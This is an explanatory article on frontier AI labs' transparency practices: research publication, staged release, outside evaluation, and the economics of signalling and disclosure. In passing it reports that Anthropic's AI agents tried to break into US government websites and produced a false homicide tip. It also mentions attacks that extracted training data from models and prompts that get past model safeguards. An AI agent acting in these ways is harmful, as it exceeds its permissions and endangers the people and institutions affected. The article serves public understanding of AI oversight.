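# Research publication, staged release and outside collaboration as transparency practices of frontier AI labs

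## What AI labs disclose, and to whom

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Much of what the public knows about these models comes from the labs themselves. The labs say they make up for this by publishing research and reports, releasing models in steps or only to chosen users, and letting outside organisations run tests. The European Union and California now have laws on the subject, but much is still voluntary, including the steps in a White House document that executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

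A general-purpose model is an AI system that can do many kinds of work. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) gives the examples of people using ChatGPT to write documents and Claude to analyse data. Either system could do both tasks. Some writers prefer the terms "foundation model" or "frontier model". *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) uses one umbrella term for all of these.

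Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that store what the model has learned. The training program repeatedly shows the model text, images or code, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. The weights can be saved as computer files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model.

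Most people use a model through a website or app that sends their requests to the developer's servers, and never hold a copy of its weights. The developer can therefore make the model refuse certain requests, keep logs, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Someone who has the weights can run the model unmonitored, train it further until it stops refusing, and study inner workings that an interface normally hides. The developer cannot recall the copy. Keeping the weights in-house does not fully protect a model, though. At a 2024 workshop that Freedom to Tinker covered, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that got a model to reveal personal information from its training data, and others that stole parts of a language model in commercial use.

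### The three practices

Labs publish scientific work, such as papers that explain a training method or a way to detect deception in a model, which other people can repeat and build on. They also publish reports on their own products. A system card describes one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks meant to prevent misuse). A risk report is a periodic written argument about the level of risk from the lab's models, and the lab may redact parts of the public version. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, bases part of its argument on eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) is low, and then lists ways the argument could fail.

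Staged release means making a model, or increasingly large versions of it, available in steps, with a review between them, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Other releases restrict who can use the model. Under structured access, people use it through an interface the developer controls; under vetted access, the developer also checks and approves users first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Barrett and colleagues list staged release and structured access among the controls that reduce risk, alongside independent audits. Less obviously, they probably also count as transparency because people outside the lab can see how a model behaves while the lab can still change course. Outsiders learn rather little this way about the lab's reasons for its decisions, and nothing about internal deployment, a lab's use of a model in its own work. Apollo Research, an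 organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal deployment, long before release.

Outside collaboration lets people outside a lab examine its models or its conduct. The familiar form is the pre-deployment evaluation, in which evaluators put questions or scenarios to a model before its release and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, and others look for bad behaviour. At the 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence explained the reason for bringing in outsiders, criticising a practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its release, since the launch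 of GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, the company listed among its testers the American and British government institutes (now US CAISI and UK AISI), Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab for a period. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises these evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe a model during training and talk to staff. Whether labs grant that much access is already disputed.

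### Transparency, openness and accountability

Transparency, openness and accountability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. A lab is transparent when it gives others information that lets them check what it does and what its models can do. It is open when it gives others its research, models or weights to use. It is accountable when someone outside the lab can demand an explanation and penalize it if the explanation is bad.

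A developer can make a model open, by letting anyone download it, without being transparent about its training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The companies averaged about 40, and training data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of downloadable models, averaged 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also offer their models for download, averaged 81. Whether a model is downloadable is therefore a poor guide to how much its developer discloses.

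The same researchers found that the average had fallen from 58 the year before. The two averages are not fully comparable, because they had rewritten the indicators and added new companies. But the new companies cannot explain the whole drop, because OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29. Some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

A lab can be transparent about a model without making it open, for example by publishing a detailed system card for a model that nobody outside the lab can use. Readers may learn a great deal from the card, but they cannot rerun the tests, so they have to trust the lab's figures or find an evaluator who has seen the model.

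A confidential report to a regulator that can impose penalties makes a lab accountable by giving it a strong reason to answer accurately, even though the public learns nothing and receives nothing. An outside evaluator, by contrast, may publish a damning assessment but cannot fine the lab, so any consequences depend on the customers, courts and legislators who read it. Anthropic makes a modest claim for its own embedded evaluators, saying that they make its accountability "more verifiable" while the company remains responsible for its models' safety.

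### Who receives what

Under a confidentiality agreement, a lab may show an evaluator material it would never publish. The table lists the kinds of things each audience can receive. Practices differ between labs, and few offer everything listed.

| What the lab discloses | The public | Vetted partners | Evaluators | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Research papers; rarely full details of training data or computing | Guidance on using the model | Source code, training data and talks with staff, as the lab allows | Whatever a law or an agreement entitles them to see |
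| Capabilities | Test results in a system card | The model itself, to try on their own work | Early versions, to test before release | Early versions, through bodies such as UK AISI and US CAISI |
| Risks | System cards and risk reports, sometimes redacted | Warnings about weaknesses, in confidence | Risk reports with redacted passages restored; internal reviews | Confidential reports and briefings |
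| Incidents | A written account, sometimes without the victims' names | Intelligence about attackers | Records of flagged behaviour | Direct notice, especially to affected agencies |
| Weights | Files to download, for open-weight models only | Use through an interface, without the files | Use of checkpoints inside the lab | Use for testing, without the files |

A lab can give outside reviewers a fuller version of a document than it publishes. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each place where a conclusion depends on this material, so readers can at least see where they are relying on METR's word.

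For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also shared non-public information about how the labs used and monitored AI internally. METR first wrote a private report for each lab. The labs then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report after that.

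Outside evaluators also get only partial access. OpenAI is to give Apollo Research training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions for selected models, some of them unreleased, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's staff at Anthropic have company hardware and office space but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the neural network), according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

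When a lab discloses an incident, its choice of audience affects how much anyone can verify. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI agents (models acting on their own over many steps) had tried to get into American government websites. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but left most of the agencies' names out of the public account at their request, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The Philadelphia Police Department had come forward itself about a false homicide tip from one of the models, so the *New York Times* could ask it what had happened, but outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of the incidents at the unnamed agencies.

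Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and that it published the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Readers can therefore learn from these cases what attackers try, but not how often such misuse happens.

### Why labs hold things back

Information that lets a critic check a lab can also help a competitor or an attacker. For example, testers might find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. An outside biologist would need the prompt and the model's answer to check whether the lab had fixed the problem, but someone trying to grow the pathogen could use both.

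In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future and to make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot make public everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

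Those two reasons deserve different weight. Withholding an attack recipe protects the public, while withholding the size of a training run mostly protects the company, though one could argue that it also slows down less careful rivals. Readers can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph which reason applies, or whether it hides something merely embarrassing. The two categories are also hard to separate. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

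The usual solution is to show the sensitive details to a trusted third party. Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer may leave details such as security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them, and Anthropic gives much the same rationale for its evaluators. This does much to keep dangerous details from attackers, provided the third party can keep a secret. It helps the public only to the extent that the third party is independent and free to speak, and Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own third parties.

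### Timeline

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for the company on 18 April, describes it as recent.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and holds back the largest version.
- March 2023: OpenAI launches GPT-4, after outside testers have worked with early versions.
- October 2023: University researchers publish the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, with an average score of 37 out of 100.
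- August 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of each other's models.
- April 2026: Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.
- October 2026: Anthropic announces that six METR employees have access to its internal systems.
- November 2026: OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors.

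## When a promise of transparency can be believed

Careful and careless labs both have reason to say they are careful, because customers, regulators and job applicants prefer to deal with careful labs and few of them can inspect a lab's internal practices. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for half a century, mostly in job markets and disputes between states, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI companies.

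### Signals, cheap talk and commitments

A signal is an action that lets observers infer a fact they cannot see for themselves, such as how thoroughly a lab tests its models. Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. "Safety is our top priority" is cheap talk because any lab can say it. The statement may well be true, but it gives a suspicious reader no reason to think so. A lab makes a commitment when it rules out some of its own future options or ensures that it will suffer if it breaks its word.

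A promise works as a commitment only if someone can notice a breach and punish it, so private assurances are worth little. After Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, commenters on the forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued over whether the company had promised not to push AI capabilities forward. According to one commenter's summary of the charge, the investor Dustin Moskovitz had said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier". Senior staff had supposedly given others a similar impression, though nobody had quotes. Without a written promise, critics could not prove a breach and Anthropic could not easily clear itself. Publishing a promise solves that problem, but the lab can still rewrite it, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

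### A worked case of costly signalling

Observers can treat an act as evidence that a company is trustworthy when an untrustworthy company would find it too expensive to imitate. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, able workers find a degree easier to get than other workers do, so employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if university taught nobody anything useful.

Suppose that a lab gains 10 units when observers believe it is careful, for example through extra customers or lighter regulation. A careful lab loses 4 by publishing a full account of its safety testing, mostly in staff time and in hints for competitors. A careless lab would lose 15, because the account would also expose the tests it skipped. Publishing therefore gives the careful lab a net gain of 6 but would give the careless lab a net loss of 5, so the careless lab doesn't publish, and anyone who sees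 a full account can conclude that a careful lab wrote it.

This works because disclosure costs the two labs different amounts. If it cost each lab 4, both would disclose, and if it cost each 12, neither would. Even a very costly gesture is poor evidence of good character if it costs everyone the same.

If the careless lab's cost falls to 6, perhaps because it can choose which tests to describe and nobody can check the rest, disclosing gives it a net gain of 4. Both labs then disclose, and observers learn nothing from it. Someone who thought that half of all labs were careful has no reason to change that estimate.

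Observers may realise this and give less credit for a disclosure. Suppose the credit is proportional to how likely they think it is that the lab is careful: 10 if they are certain, 6 if they think the chance is 60 per cent. If half of all labs are careful, the outcome is stable when all the careful labs and two thirds of the careless ones disclose. A lab that discloses then has a 60 per cent chance of being careful, and its credit of 6 equals a careless lab's cost of disclosing. Observers still learn something, but much less than when that cost was 15.

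*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easy it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for. It also raises the question of how a signal's meaning shifts as companies respond to perverse incentives. The meaning of system cards could easily shift in this way. A lab stood out by publishing one when the practice was new, but once publication is routine, readers have to judge what is in the card.

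### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this theory to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, following *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), a study of how states make threats believable. Quek classified the signals by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The examples below apply each kind to one of the labs' transparency practices.

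| Kind | When the lab pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Outside collaboration: a public promise to let outsiders test every model before release |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Research publication: a paper and code for an expensive safety method, which rivals can then use free of charge |
| Installment costs | Later, often bit by bit | No | Staged release: the sales a lab loses in each month that it holds a model back |
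| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it earns some of the cost back by keeping its word | Outside collaboration: a secure workspace for evaluators, which makes each later evaluation cheaper |

Real decisions usually combine these signals. A lab that delays a release can end the delay whenever it likes by releasing the model, and Quek points out that such installment costs may need a tying-hands commitment to support them. So a lab that states publicly what has to happen before release should be more believable than one that only waits. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender suffers a penalty if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands best, because a lab never recovers a sunk cost, whether or not it keeps its word.

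Quek also tested which costs people find persuasive. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which Country X threatens Country Z with war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a low cost made the threat no more credible than no cost did, while a high cost made it much more credible. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even when low.

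If the public judges AI companies in the same way, a lab will gain no trust from a pledge it could break with only slight embarrassment, but committing modest resources to the promised work up front might help. This is far from certain, because the participants were judging threats between imaginary countries and Quek told them exactly how much each signal cost. People who follow AI companies rarely have that information. The experiments also measured whether people believed a signal, which doesn't show that they were right to believe it.

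### The GPT-4 system card and the delay of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* compares two decisions by AI companies, one of which was OpenAI's decision to publish a system card when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had been evaluating the model and trying to break its safeguards since training ended in August 2022, and that the safeguards still had limitations. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner found that researchers had received the card well, but that it had done less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview", built on a model that customers already used widely. But its success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed up internal product reviews.

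Anthropic had built its chatbot Claude but held it back until another company had released a similarly capable one. The CSET paper treats the lost revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks. Nobody can know how Claude would have sold in 2022, and Amodei has an interest in the answer. A delay is also hard to interpret from outside, since a company that is holding back a product looks much like one whose product isn't ready. OpenAI also waited about seven months after training GPT-4 to launch it, which must have cost it sales too. The paper's more durable lesson is that audiences judge a company on everything it does, including things it never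 meant as a signal.

The paper then caused a row, because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the *New York Times* in November 2023 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had reprimanded her. He told colleagues in an email that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of those developing AI. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," Altman wrote. His point is consistent with costly-signalling theory, since a director who criticises her own company risks her seat, so outsiders will suspect that she has good reason.

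Senior leaders at OpenAI discussed whether to remove Toner. Within weeks the board instead fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he was back within days. Toner later said that after the paper came out, Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a similar account from *The New Yorker*, which relied on an unnamed source.

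Toner has said that the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman, so the paper was at most one cause among several. Her broader complaint was that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said its members learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She and Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). If their account is right, even people with formal power over a lab can struggle to find out what it is doing.

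### Silence as bad news

A more hopeful argument is that companies will disclose even unflattering facts without a law requiring it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. In the sales model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any information a seller withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

Suppose five labs' safety testing deserves scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each lab knows its own score and can prove it. Readers know the five scores but not which lab has which. If all five labs stay silent, readers assume each one scores the average, 60. The labs at 80 and 100 then gain by publishing. Once they have, readers lower their estimate of the silent labs to 40, the average of those left, so the lab at 60 publishes too. The estimate then drops to 30, so the lab at 40 publishes. Only the lab at 20 is still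 silent, and readers can now infer its score. Economists call this process unraveling.

The process is clearly incomplete among AI companies, given their low scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The argument depends on several premises, and each is doubtful for AI.

Readers must be able to check what they are told. Glode et al. (2018) describe this as a common assumption in the theory, including in Grossman's and Milgrom's work. Anyone can check whether a lab has published a system card or how a public model answers a question, but outsiders can check the result of a private test on an unreleased model only if the lab gives them access.

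Readers also have to know that the company has the information. From outside, a lab that never ran a test looks the same as one hiding a bad result, so a lab that fears a bad result has a reason not to run the test. Employees would know whether the test was run, but they may have their own reasons to stay quiet. According to Hetzner, *Vox* revealed in 2024 that OpenAI had threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' vested equity if they disparaged the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents.

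The theory also depends on disclosure having few drawbacks. Suppose that publishing has drawbacks equal to 35 points for each of the five labs. The lab at 100 still gains by publishing, because readers would otherwise rate it at 60. Readers then rate the other four at 50. The lab at 80 would gain 30 points by publishing, less than the 35 it would lose, so it stays silent and the unraveling stops after one step. Readers can't tell the four silent labs apart, even though they differ greatly in quality.

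Transparency may well be getting riskier for frontier labs, because a more capable model gives attackers more to exploit and competitors more to copy. For this reason, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing between labs and the federal government to be insufficient.

Finally, readers have to treat silence as a bad sign. If they kept assuming 60 of every silent lab, the labs at 20 and 40 would do better by saying nothing. Readers don't always treat silence this way, and sometimes they would be wrong to. *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely, and that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings do not display them. A famous lab might likewise stay silent because it feels it has nothing to prove.

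A company may also keep quiet because it is unsure what its audience wants to hear. A high score on a hacking test may attract a customer who wants a capable model and alarm a regulator, and both read the same system card. Unraveling should therefore work best for narrow facts that everyone interprets the same way and can verify, such as whether an outside evaluator tested a model before release.

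### Making claims checkable

Other people can make a false claim harder to get away with by making it easier to check. In the worked case, that would raise the careless lab's cost from 6 back towards 15. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) collects ways to do this. In the paper's terms, a developer earns trust by providing evidence for its claims, and is trustworthy if it routinely provides enough evidence.

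Some mechanisms for checking a developer's claims are institutional. Outside auditors can inspect the developer's records and report whether they support its claims. Red teams, people who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, can test whether the safeguards hold. Developers can pay bounties to anyone who finds a flaw, and share accounts of incidents so that others can compare them with what the company promised.

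Other mechanisms are technical. An audit trail, a log of the steps in building and running a system, lets an investigator reconstruct what happened. Interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, could in time let an auditor look for a hidden flaw directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. Precise measurement of the computing power used in training would make it possible to check a claim about the size of a training run. The paper also recommends giving academics more computing power, because a claim can hardly be checked if only another rich company has the computing power to test it.

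Most of these mechanisms help only if the developer cooperates. A company can choose a friendly auditor, limit what the red team attacks, or keep a log that omits awkward decisions. Brundage and colleagues accept that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, and that the existence and enforcement of laws also matter greatly.

### Why competition wears down caution

Competition may lead a company to break even a sincere promise of transparency. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each company may do better by cutting corners although all would do better if none did. Taking care takes time and money, and a company that does it alone may lose customers and investors to less careful competitors.

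In a made-up example, two labs can each take care or rush. If both take care, each gets 8 points, and if both rush, each gets 4. If only one rushes, it gets 10 and the careful lab gets 3. A lab therefore does better by rushing whatever the other does, since it gets 10 instead of 8 if the other takes care and 4 instead of 3 if the other rushes. So both labs rush and get 4 each, although they would each have got 8 if both had taken care.

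The paper lists five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a quantity in this game. Cooperation becomes easier if mutual care is worth more (the 8), mutual rushing is worth less (the 4), a lab loses less by being careful alone (the 3), or a lab gains less by being the only one to rush (the 10). It also becomes easier with more trust, meaning that each lab assigns a higher probability to the other taking care. If fines or lost customers reduce the lone rusher's payoff from 10 to 7, each lab does better by taking care as long as it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

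Credible disclosure can thus matter to a rival as much as to the public. If one lab can verify that another is testing its models, it has less reason to fear that its own caution will be wasted. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs that discourage cooperation, such as the idea that companies' interests conflict more than they do. But better information is not enough in the original version of the game, where a lab gains by rushing even if it is certain that its rival will take care, so someone has to change the payoffs.

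Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion from experience. They wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, but that they no longer believed self-governance could reliably withstand "the pressure of profit incentives". Their verdict calls for some caution because they had just lost a boardroom fight at the company, though they had also seen more of its governance than most of its critics.

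### Caution as advertising

A lab that says its model is too dangerous to release is also telling everyone how powerful the model is. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview while keeping the model from general release because of its hacking ability, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. If the publicity earns more than the lost sales cost, a careless lab would do the same, so observers can't treat the restraint as a costly signal. In his account of the Claude delay, Amodei likewise tells listeners both that Anthropic behaved responsibly and that it had a chatbot before ChatGPT.

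*Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, sets out the cynics' best question: if Mythos is so dangerous, why did Anthropic release another model, Fable, and why fight a government that is doing what the company says it wants? The article describes Anthropic's actions as understandable and the company as unusual mainly in how it justifies them. It also argues that dismissing Mythos as not powerful enough to worry about misses the point, because the next model, or the one after that, will be.

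A warning can be good for business and still be true, so a commercial motive doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. The harder problem is that a lab with a mediocre model could issue the same warning and lose few sales by withholding it. Letting selected outsiders use the model makes that bluff risky, because they may find the model ordinary and say so, if their agreements with the lab allow it. But if they confirm that the model is powerful, they confirm a claim that also advertises it. To judge whether the lab sacrificed any revenue for safety, an outsider would need to know how much a general release would have earned and how much the restricted one earned instead.

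## Publishing research: does it help attackers or defenders more

A lab that publishes a paper gives it to everyone at once, including competitors and people who would misuse it, and cannot take it back. How much that matters depends on the kind of research. Capability research makes models better at tasks, for example by finding a cheaper way to train them. Safety research tries to keep models doing what their developers intend, or to limit the damage when they don't. Other research covers misuse and social effects, such as fraud, propaganda and lost jobs.

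A single project can help both attackers and defenders. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, so that people could learn to defend against them. This required building a good propaganda generator, and several months later the team let anyone download the full model. The team also built a detector. But when it used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch, according to Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could do the same.

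### Bostrom's kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a lab can be open about some things and secretive about others, and that the consequences depend on what it shares. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online.

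| What the lab is open about | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Useful techniques spread faster, and one group is less likely to monopolise AI | Competitors catch up, so the leading lab can't afford to slow down | Good in the near term, risky when very advanced AI is close |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Outsiders can improve them and other labs can use them | Sharing them may reveal other secrets | Good, if little else leaks |
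| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | The race between labs may speed up | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Projects with widely shared goals gain support, and rivals have less to fear | Little | Generally good |

Bostrom also lists openness about data, but gives no separate verdict on it.

His main worry about open science and code is that they narrow the gap between labs. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of an AI system is finished. A lab with a year's lead can add the mechanism and still be ahead. If its competitors have its code and are only two months behind, it has to give up either the mechanism or the lead. The more labs are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the mechanism.

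There is also a serious case for openness. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had all the power. Bostrom accepts that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but argues that some technologies may favour attack so strongly that spreading them widely ends in disaster, however many well-meaning people also have them. He also thinks outsiders are especially useful for safety work, because developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether a system is capable but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety.

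One compromise is to publish freely now and stop when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom thinks this could capture most of the near-term benefits, since today's findings will probably have spread anyway by the time they matter most. But a lab that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not credibly committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter has this weakness, because OpenAI warned in it that it would publish less but left itself free to decide when.

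### Whether a finding favours attack or defence

Bostrom was mostly concerned with the long-term race to build advanced AI. Shevlane and Dafoe addressed the narrower question of whether publishing a particular finding leads to more deliberate harm or less. They left out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a finding could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe start with what attackers would have learned anyway. If attackers can learn a technique on their own or from one another, a paper adds little to the danger. Researchers often go further and say that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in the field could use it, and suggest that researchers consider what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That's a reasonable standard for a profession, but a single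 lab still faces the collective action problem, since its restraint may achieve nothing except to let a competitor publish first.

Attackers also have to be able to apply what they read. Some publications contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useless without years of training or expensive equipment. People gain most if they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An original insight helps experts, working code helps people who couldn't write it, and a model's weights help people who couldn't afford to train one. A lab can therefore publish an idea and withhold the code, though others may soon write their own.

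Defenders gain from publication only if they didn't already know about the problem. If a system has thousands of possible flaws, they benefit from learning which one attackers can exploit, but another warning adds little when a technology has one obvious misuse, such as writing spam.

The benefit of publication depends on whether anyone can find a fix, and on how many more people start looking for one because of it. The fix also has to reach the people at risk, which can take minutes when a company changes its own website but takes years when every office building needs new locks.

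### A flaw with a patch and a finding without one

The danger of publishing an attack technique depends heavily on the fix. One measure of that danger is the number of attackers who know the technique, multiplied by the share of targets that are unprotected and by the number of months they stay unprotected.

Suppose 40 attackers already know about a flaw in a popular program, and measure each month's danger as the number of attackers who know about it multiplied by the share of users still exposed. If the researcher who finds the flaw says nothing and no one fixes it, the danger over a year is 40 × 12, or 480. If she instead tells the software company privately, it may write a patch within a month. Suppose she then publishes, 90 per cent of users install the patch, and the number of attackers who know about the flaw rises to 70. The danger is then 40 in the first month and 77 over the other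 eleven (70 × 10 per cent × 11), a total of 117.

Most of the benefit here comes from the patch. If the company had issued it without a public announcement and 90 per cent of users had still installed it, the total would have been only 84, but if only half had installed it, the total would have been 260. Publication therefore does more good than harm, despite the extra attackers, when it leads enough users to install the patch.

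Suppose only 5 attackers know a technique that has no good defence. Publishing it raises that number to 35 and lets a tenth of the targets protect themselves. The danger over the year rises from 60 to 378. If defenders had a patch for this technique as good as the one for the software flaw, the total after publication would be about 44, less than the 60 without publication.

Shevlane and Dafoe give examples of findings with no easy fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. In his own field, computer security, researchers usually publish flaws after giving the vendor time to fix them. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better bunkers.

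### Why AI often lacks a patch

Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Automatic detection might help, but it could mean monitoring everyone's calls and flagging many innocent ones, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. The large technology companies that need to build defences are also the most likely to have made the discovery themselves, so they may gain little from its publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

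They reached this conclusion from analogies, without counting actual harms, and it fits some AI research better than others. When a model such as Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws in software, a patch is often possible, much as it was before AI. If someone publishes a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, a lab that runs the model on its own servers can try to block it for all users. It can't do that for copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A sensible publication policy would therefore have to consider each finding and the systems it affects, which is more work than applying a general rule in favour of openness or secrecy.

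### What labs have stopped publishing

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave test results but left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power behind it, and how the company built its training dataset. The report cited competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

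Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, was for years among the most prolific publishers of AI research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that it had made publishing harder. The lab now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Some former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could exploit or results that made its Gemini models look bad. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and published hundreds of papers a year. A person close to the lab denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it gives affected companies time to fix a flaw before publishing.

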